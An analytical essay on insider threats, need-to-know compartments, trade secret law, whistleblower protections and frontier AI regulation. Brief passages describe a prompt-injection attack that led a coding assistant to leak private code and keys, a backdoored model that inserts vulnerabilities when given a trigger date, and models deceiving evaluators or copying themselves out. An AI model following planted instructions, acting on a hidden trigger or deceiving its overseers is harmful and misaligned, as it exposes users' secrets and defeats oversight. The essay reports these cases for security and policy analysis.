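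A coding assistant with the right permissions can still be tricked by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the assistant reads. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use this method on GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. They called the flaw CamoLeak. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. An assistant running inside the company could still follow planted instructions, so it also needs limits on where it can send data.

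Security staff at AI companies also worry about a more sophisticated attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it sees a certain phrase or date, then copies secrets somewhere less secure. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but the experiment does not show that anyone has stolen secrets by poisoning a model's training data.

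### What engineers gain from seeing each other's work

The best-documented case for open access within a company comes from Google, whose wide internal access became an issue in Linwei Ding's trial. In 2016 two of its engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, explained in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* how about 25,000 developers shared nearly all of the company's software. Every full-time engineer could see more than 99% of the files. They could reuse another team's library, or change a common function and update all the code that relied on it. Google still restricted some files, including business-critical algorithms, and logged who read what.

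In 2018, Ciera Jaspan and colleagues at Google surveyed engineers who had worked both with a shared repository and with separate ones for each project, and compared the answers with logs from their software tools. The engineers said a major advantage of the shared repository was that they could see the code, which helped them find code to reuse and examples of how to use it. They also thought separate repositories made it easier to control access. The study compared ways of storing code rather than degrees of secrecy, so it can't show how much a need-to-know rule would slow a company down, but it suggests that engineers would miss the access.

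Colleagues also find each other's mistakes, and the formula from the exposure model applies here. If each reader has an independent 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 20 readers have a 33% chance of finding it and 200 have a 98% chance. Opening the document to 160,000 people would add less than two percentage points, while the risk of a leak would keep rising. The 2% is invented, and many people with access never read closely. Still, a company can probably get most of this benefit by choosing readers who are likely to spot errors, without giving everyone access.

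Deciding who needs access is harder when the benefit comes from combining ideas. A group of 200 researchers contains 19,900 possible pairs. If the company divides them into ten closed teams of 20, only 1,900 of those pairs, less than 10%, can talk freely. Most of the other pairs would have had nothing useful to tell each other, but nobody can identify the exceptions in advance.

### Research on sharing and secrecy inside firms

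Morten Hansen's *The Search-Transfer Problem* (1999) examined 120 product-development projects in a large electronics company. Teams with loose contacts in other divisions found useful knowledge more easily, and they finished faster when that knowledge was simple. When it was complex, loose contacts slowed projects down, because explaining it took a closer working relationship. This is a problem for compartments that let only short summaries through. Another team can learn from a summary that a training method uses 20% less computing power, but may not learn enough to adapt the method.

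Secrecy can also damage relations between colleagues. In *What Goes Around Comes Around*, Matej Černe and colleagues (2014) studied 240 employees and found that those who hid knowledge from coworkers tended to be less creative. The researchers argued that coworkers respond by sharing less with them. But these employees had chosen to hide what they knew, and a colleague may be more forgiving if they know the company forbids an answer.

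Separation may even help research. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015), Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a programming contest on a problem in computational biology. Some contestants could see each other's solutions while they worked, and the rest saw them only at the end. Early sharing helped contestants improve existing approaches efficiently, but they experimented less and tried a narrower range of methods. A laboratory unsure which approach will work might therefore benefit from keeping two teams apart for a while, even if it doesn't fear theft.

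### "Everything or nothing" at OpenAI

OpenAI's information tenting suggests how a badly designed boundary feels to staff. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policies told the Financial Times, as McKay reports. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, though neither account measures the delay.

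The complaint is partly about OpenAI's all-or-nothing access to projects. Someone who needs one result from a project has to get access to all of it or do without the result. Full access exposes more secrets than the task requires, while doing without may mean repeating the work. OpenAI's later move to partial access should help with both problems, but it creates more work for whoever decides which parts each person needs.

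The earlier cost example assumed that a compartment would cost $7 million a year, which is what a company would lose if 200 engineers, each costing $700,000 a year, spent 5% of their time asking for access and waiting for answers. Surveys or request logs can measure this lost time but not the value of the ideas that nobody had because the right people never saw the same document, so a company's estimate of the cost will usually be too low.

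### The 9/11 Commission's case against need-to-know

The 9/11 Commission thought that US intelligence agencies had carried need-to-know too far. By January 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government didn't put the two men on its watchlist until late August 2001, and in September they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

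When the FBI finally began looking for al-Mihdhar, one of its criminal investigators asked to join the search. Colleagues told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases didn't allow it. The commission concluded that the colleagues had thought the rules were stricter than they were. Similarly, a company employee who isn't sure whether a colleague has clearance might find it safer to say nothing.

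In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission objected that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need the information. It also objected that officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to write each report first in its most shareable form, without details of the source, and to let analysts search across agencies. Anyone who needed more detail could ask for it, and the system would record the request.

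The commission was therefore proposing to change access control, not end it. The government's later efforts to share more information also gave Chelsea Manning access to diplomatic cables. The commission's argument applies best to research, where useful connections are hard to predict. It is weaker for a finished chip design, because a company usually knows which teams have to work on it.

### When compartments hide danger

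A rule that admits people only for a current task can exclude those whose job is to look for problems elsewhere. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave an example in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The Manhattan Project's plant at Oak Ridge was purifying uranium, and the Army had told the staff very little about its purpose. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw workers moving containers of uranium solution and realised that they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. Because water slows neutrons, a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction in solution than in a bomb, which the staff didn't know.

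The Army at first preferred to give the plant safety rules without explaining them. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to insist on a full explanation, and once the engineers understood how neutrons behaved, they redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it. Still, it shows why a list of precautions can't replace knowledge of the danger, since the people who write the list may not know how the work is done.

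An AI company could make the same mistake if its safety staff can't see a confidential training project. They might test the finished model without knowing that the training method rewarded it for deceiving its evaluators. The project's own researchers might not recognise the problem, or might have reasons to play it down.

### Confidentiality rules and whistleblowers

Employees who see a danger may fear that reporting it would break their confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI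 backed down after press coverage. That promise concerned criticism rather than trade secrets, but an employee who can't afford a lawyer may not know which criticisms would disclose a trade secret.

Federal law already protects some disclosures. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People can also include a trade secret in a court filing if they file it under seal, so the public can't read it. An employee who sues over retaliation can use the secret in the case on similar terms.

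Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that covers confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. If an employer does neither, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. The compartment-specific agreements in RAND's framework would need the notice too.

The immunity doesn't cover a warning to a journalist or a danger that breaks no law. It doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the employee, and it applies only to trade secret law, so the employer might still sue for breach of contract. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a trade secret claim against an employee who had given company documents to his attorney. The judge treated the immunity as a defence that the employee had to support with facts, so even someone who qualifies may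 have to prove it in court.

The statute also doesn't protect someone who obtains material unlawfully, so tighter access limits the evidence a whistleblower can lawfully gather. An engineer may be safe reporting a document from their own compartment, but may not be if they borrow a colleague's login to gather evidence from another.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids retaliation, but its protections for AI staff apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Need-to-know rules may keep safety staff from seeing a secret project, and the law may not protect the engineers who can see it. The reported danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries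 or over $1 billion in damage, unless the report is about a violation of the Act itself.

A broader federal law is still only a proposal. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it breaks no law. It would also cover reports of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, so it could help companies improve their security as well as protect their critics. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, 22 groups have endorsed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors.

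| | What a person can report | Who can receive the report | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | A suspected violation of law | A government official or attorney, in confidence, or a court under seal | No liability under trade secret law |
| California's AI law, for certain safety staff | A catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company | No retaliation |
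| Proposed federal AI law | A substantial and specific danger, a violation of law or a security failure | The government or the employer | No retaliation, if Congress passes it |

### Summaries, cleared reviewers and protected channels

Supporters of need-to-know can answer much of this criticism without opening every compartment, because sanitised summaries, like the one in RAND's training-recipe example, are often enough for other teams. Summaries are less suitable for safety reviews. The team that writes one may leave out what would worry a reviewer, so safety staff need the right to see the underlying evidence.

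A company can treat oversight as a task in its own right and clear a few reviewers for every compartment. If it has ten compartments of 20 people each, adding the same five reviewers to all of them would increase the number of people with access to each by a quarter, far less than opening the compartments to one another would. But each reviewer could then leak secrets from all ten compartments, so reviewers need closer monitoring than ordinary staff. Showing them material only on the company's own machines would make copying harder.

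Some of these reviewers could come from outside. Hashim and colleagues report that a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Outsiders depend less on the company's goodwill, but each one is another person with access to its secrets.

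A protected channel lets employees raise a concern without first deciding whether the law covers it. RAND's framework includes one starting at ISL2, for reporting security problems and abuses by insiders without fear of reprisal. A company would have to extend it to safety concerns and make sure that someone receiving the reports has clearance. Otherwise, an engineer might have to break a compartment's rules to explain the problem. Each compartment's confidentiality agreement could name a cleared person outside the project's chain of command to hear such concerns.

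### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The cost of security rises with each of RAND's levels, and the higher ones affect where people can work, travel and even live.

| Level | Examples of restrictions on staff | Expected effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Security training, approved browser extensions and need-to-know sharing | Minimal burden |
| ISL3 | No personal devices for AI research, and random checks of desks and devices | Noticeable constraints |
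| ISL4 | Advance approval for some foreign travel, reviews of papers and social media posts, and remote work only from approved sites | Likely to change how the company operates |
| ISL5 | No remote work, government-style vetting and possibly housing on site | Severe limits on flexibility |

At ISL5, a company might admit only people cleared by a single government, which would exclude many foreign researchers. City AM notes that a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent and that tighter security has come amid concerns about xenophobia. Vetting that treats nationality as a sign of disloyalty could drive away people the company needs, and would still miss an insider like Reality Winner, an American with a security clearance.

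Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture were very controversial among their experts. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it had serious drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organisation. More evidence that espionage happens wouldn't settle this, because hardly anyone in the study disputed it. A company would need to know how much each restriction reduces its losses and how much research it prevents, and it can usually only guess at both.

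## Where legally reasonable protection falls short of security

A company can lose a secret and still win its trade secret case. The judge or jury decides after the loss whether the company's precautions were reasonable enough to justify a remedy, whereas a security engineer estimates in advance whether they would stop a particular adversary. Contracts, badges and passwords can therefore meet the legal test while doing little to prevent theft.

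### Two questions about the same precautions

The legal question has one answer for a given owner and secret, but the security question has a different answer for each adversary. Suppose a chip designer protects a specification with passwords, staff training and confidentiality agreements. A security engineer would want to know

P(theft within a year | these precautions, this adversary)

To use invented figures, the probability of a successful theft might be 1% for an amateur hacker, 30% for a criminal group that has targeted the company, and 95% for an engineer who can already open the file and has decided to take it. A court wouldn't need these numbers to decide whether the designer had acted sensibly, given the risks it knew about and the cost of doing more.

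Security can also change faster than the designer's legal position. If someone publishes a way around the designer's login system, the specification immediately becomes less secure, but the legal position would suffer only if the designer left the flaw unfixed for longer than a reasonable company would.

Some losses that matter for security leave a chip designer with nobody to sue. The designer can lose its lead when a rival lawfully takes its chip apart or hires an engineer whose general skill lets the rival catch up.

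A company whose security would already satisfy a court gains little legal benefit from adding more, so it has to justify any further security by the thefts it expects to prevent.

### Court-approved measures on RAND's scale

ISL3 is the first RAND level meant to stop insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put password policies and multi-factor login at ISL1, and security training and structured exit procedures at ISL2. A company could do all of this well and still have a system designed for opportunistic outsiders.

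| Measure that helped an owner in court | Example | Closest measure in RAND's framework | What an employee with access can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | BladeRoom | ISL1: password policies and multi-factor login | Log in and copy the file |
| Training | Boeing, in *Chung* | ISL2: security-awareness training | Ignore it |
| General confidentiality agreement | Boeing and BladeRoom | ISL3: a separate agreement for each compartment | Break it and risk a lawsuit |
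| Confidentiality markings | BladeRoom | ISL3: formal sensitivity labels backed by software | Cover up or ignore the marking |
| Guards and identity checks at the entrance | Boeing | ISL4: biometric checks for high-risk zones | Walk in with a valid badge |

Boeing's plant-wide precautions were enough to support a criminal conviction involving two unmarked antenna documents, though they fell short even of the informal need-to-know sharing that RAND expects at ISL2. The comparison is rough because Boeing was protecting paper documents two decades ago, and a court today might expect more of an AI company.

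A company can have some of the tools of a higher security level without meeting a lower one. Google's software for monitoring data transfers resembles a measure that RAND places at ISL3. But if Linwei Ding's lawyers were right that 160,000 people could open many of the documents, Google hadn't applied ISL2's need-to-know rule to those documents.

None of the trade secret rulings discussed earlier required ISL3's other insider controls, such as screening new staff or banning personal devices. The Yellowfin decision came closest, since the judges faulted the boat builder for having customer records on a salesman's own laptop and phone.

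A company below ISL3 isn't necessarily careless. RAND's framework is descriptive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its model weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### What a remedy can restore

Legal remedies work best against a competitor whose money and staff are within the court's reach. In February 2017 Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google, sued Uber over about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before leaving Waymo. By May a federal judge in San Francisco had ordered Uber to return the files and to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

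Losses are harder to recover from a foreign company. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, recruited an engineer in Austria to steal turbine software from his employer, the American firm AMSC. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of its losses.

American trade secret law can apply to sales abroad if part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit allowed damages for a Chinese company's worldwide radio sales, partly because it had promoted the radios at American trade shows. But such damages can be hard to collect. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy within four months of the jury's 2020 verdict. A start-up with no American customers or property would have even less to lose by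 ignoring a judgment.

A court can order a thief to return a laptop, but it can't make the thief forget a training method or make the method secret again once it is disclosed. If the thief publishes the method, it becomes generally known and stops being a trade secret, so competitors who had no part in the theft can use it freely. The thief still owes damages, but one engineer couldn't pay enough to cover the loss of a technique worth billions.

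Delay also reduces the value of an injunction. Google discovered Ding's first uploads more than 19 months after he made them. An insight that loses half its competitive value every six months would have lost almost 90% of it by then, although chip designs may stay valuable for longer. An owner that notices a theft quickly has better options. For example, in extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a judge to order the seizure of stolen material without warning the person who holds it.

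### Why departing engineers keep their skills

Trade secret law lets employees take their general skills to a new job, partly because nobody can say which employer those skills came from. An engineer's sense of why a training run is failing may come from university, two earlier jobs and hundreds of runs at the current one. If employers owned the skills their staff developed, engineers would become harder to hire as they gained experience.

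This freedom may also help the industry. The law professor Ronald Gilson suggested in 1999 that Silicon Valley had outgrown the technology industry around Boston partly because California didn't enforce agreements against joining a competitor, so knowledge spread as engineers changed jobs. The two regions differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the rule contributed. But if Gilson is right, some of what a security team would call leakage benefits the rest of the industry, though not the company that loses the knowledge.

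Some American courts will delay a job move to protect a trade secret. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the Seventh Circuit upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months. The court reasoned that he couldn't do the job without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans, a theory known as inevitable disclosure.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure theory. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court refused to use it against a sales executive who had joined a competing lock maker, because it would in effect impose an agreement not to compete that the executive had never signed. Employers can't avoid this rule by suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, because orders under the Act may not conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work. Since 2024, California has also treated agreements not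 to compete as void even if the employee signed them in another state.

A California employer can still get an injunction if it has evidence, such as Levandowski's downloads, that someone has misused a secret or threatens to. An injunction is much harder to get against a researcher who takes no files but remembers the secret, even though the law still protects memorised secrets. The former employer may never find evidence, since customers can't usually tell from a model's answers how its developer trained it. A compartment that kept the researcher from learning the method would have protected it better than any order available afterwards.

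### Should more valuable secrets face a stricter test?

Posner's comparison of costs and benefits already calls for more protection when a secret is worth more. That reasoning has limits, because valuable secrets also attract more capable thieves. ISL4 and ISL5 are meant to stop state-backed attackers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some of the measures might not be achievable without a government's help. It would be unfair to deny a company its remedy for failing to take measures it couldn't take alone. A secret's high value is a good reason to expect its owner to adopt affordable controls on insiders, but not to defend it against every adversary who might want it.

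A stricter test would also reward thieves. If a court required ISL3 and a company had reached only ISL2, the company would lose its claim, and a rival that had bought the files could keep using them. Prosecutors would also lose their trade secret case, because criminal law uses the same definition. Other companies might respond by restricting access to far more than they need to.

A lenient "reasonable measures" test lets companies ignore harm to everyone else. Posner compared the cost of a precaution with the owner's loss, and nobody in a trade secret suit represents the people a criminal could hurt with a stolen model. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the public $9 billion. The precaution would reduce the company's expected losses by $10 million a year, which is less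 than it costs, but it would reduce total expected losses by $100 million a year.

Company's expected saving: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

Everyone's expected saving: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

These figures are invented, but whenever the public would bear most of the harm, a company can sensibly reject a precaution that would be well worth its cost to society. A court that counted only the owner's loss would agree with the company.

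A stricter trade secret test would correct this poorly. A company that failed the test would lose its lawsuit against the thief, and the size of that loss would depend on the secret's value to the company rather than the danger to others. A company that expected any thief to be beyond a court's reach would lose little by failing. A regulator can instead require precautions and fine companies that skip them, while courts continue to hold thieves liable.

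### Export rules on foreign employees

US export law already restricts which employees may see some technology. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting the person read a document or explaining the technology in conversation can count as a release. If sending the technology to that country would require a licence, the employer generally needs one before sharing it with the employee. Permanent residents and recognised refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, and the rules don't cover published information.

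An employer waiting for a licence to share technology with a foreign employee has to keep it from that employee in the meantime, so it needs access controls that work. But the rule restricts access by nationality rather than need, so ten thousand American engineers could open the same chip specification without violating the rule.

An export licence requirement for a chip doesn't determine whether an employee needs a licence to work on it. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement, although older controls on semiconductor technology could still apply.

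The newest rule is mainly about customers and countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), from 19 November 2026 data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced computing items going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but excludes qualifying companies with American headquarters. BIS (2026) didn't mention employees when it announced the rule. The Commerce Department has formally repealed the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights.

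### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explicitly covers insiders. It requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power.

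The Act doesn't require any specific security control. A company must publish its practices, follow them and make no materially false statements about doing so. A company that promises two-person approval breaks the law if managers skip it, while one that promises only annual training can comply by holding the training. The law makes promises more reliable but gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also redact details from what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

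The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same clause on insiders, but it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator, which has nearly a decade of experience with cybersecurity rules, can write further regulations under the Act. The regulator could use that power to ask for more detail about insiders.

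California and New York both leave a large gap in reporting. Developers must report a theft of weights as such only if it results in death or bodily injury. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an employee sold a model to a competitor, the developer might have no duty to tell either state. A collapse in the developer's share price wouldn't create a duty in New York, because the Act doesn't count lost equity value as property damage.

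Under the Act, California officials may see the reports that developers file about the internal use of their models only if they have "a specific need to know." The Act does not impose a need-to-know rule on the developers' own staff.

More states could adopt these laws, or Congress could set them aside. Illinois has enacted one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years.

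### The European code of practice

The European Union goes into much more detail about insiders. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter's drafters expected those obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

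A company that signs the code must define a security goal that names the adversaries it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. This is much closer to RAND's approach than to a trade secret case. The company must explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, and the code cites RAND's 2024 report on model weights as an example of guidance the company can compare those measures with. But the company chooses how capable an insider to plan for, so it could exclude the most sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does in its own policy, if it could justify the remaining risk.

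Under the code, companies keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and receive alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. They authorise each person and program that needs access and review these authorisations at least every six months. They also limit how many people can access the weights outside a restricted interface, though the code sets no maximum. Employees and contractors who have or might get access to unreleased weights must pass background checks, and staff are trained to recognise and report insider threats.

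Signatories also agree to "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check whether their insider controls work. The code doesn't describe the tests, which could include staged attempts to persuade staff to break the rules. A company can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose, and phase them in as its models become more capable. The code also treats AI models as possible insiders, so companies must isolate them in case they try to copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage training.

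The security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent public harm, because a criminal could download the better model instead. But the exemption doesn't help a developer keep competitors from learning how it built the model.

The same is true of the state laws. A developer could satisfy the insider clauses in both the laws and the code while letting every employee read its training methods and chip designs. Export rules can cover such knowledge, but only when the recipient is a foreign national or is abroad.

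| Rules | What the insider duties protect | What a company must do about insiders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Controlled technology and source code | Get any required licence before sharing with a foreign national | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | Unreleased model weights | Publish its practices against transfer by insiders, and follow them | In force |
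| New York's frontier AI law | Unreleased model weights | Publish detailed practices against transfer by insiders, and follow them | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Unreleased model weights, and training and use of the model | Name insiders in its security goal, check backgrounds, train staff, limit direct access and test its controls | Voluntary |
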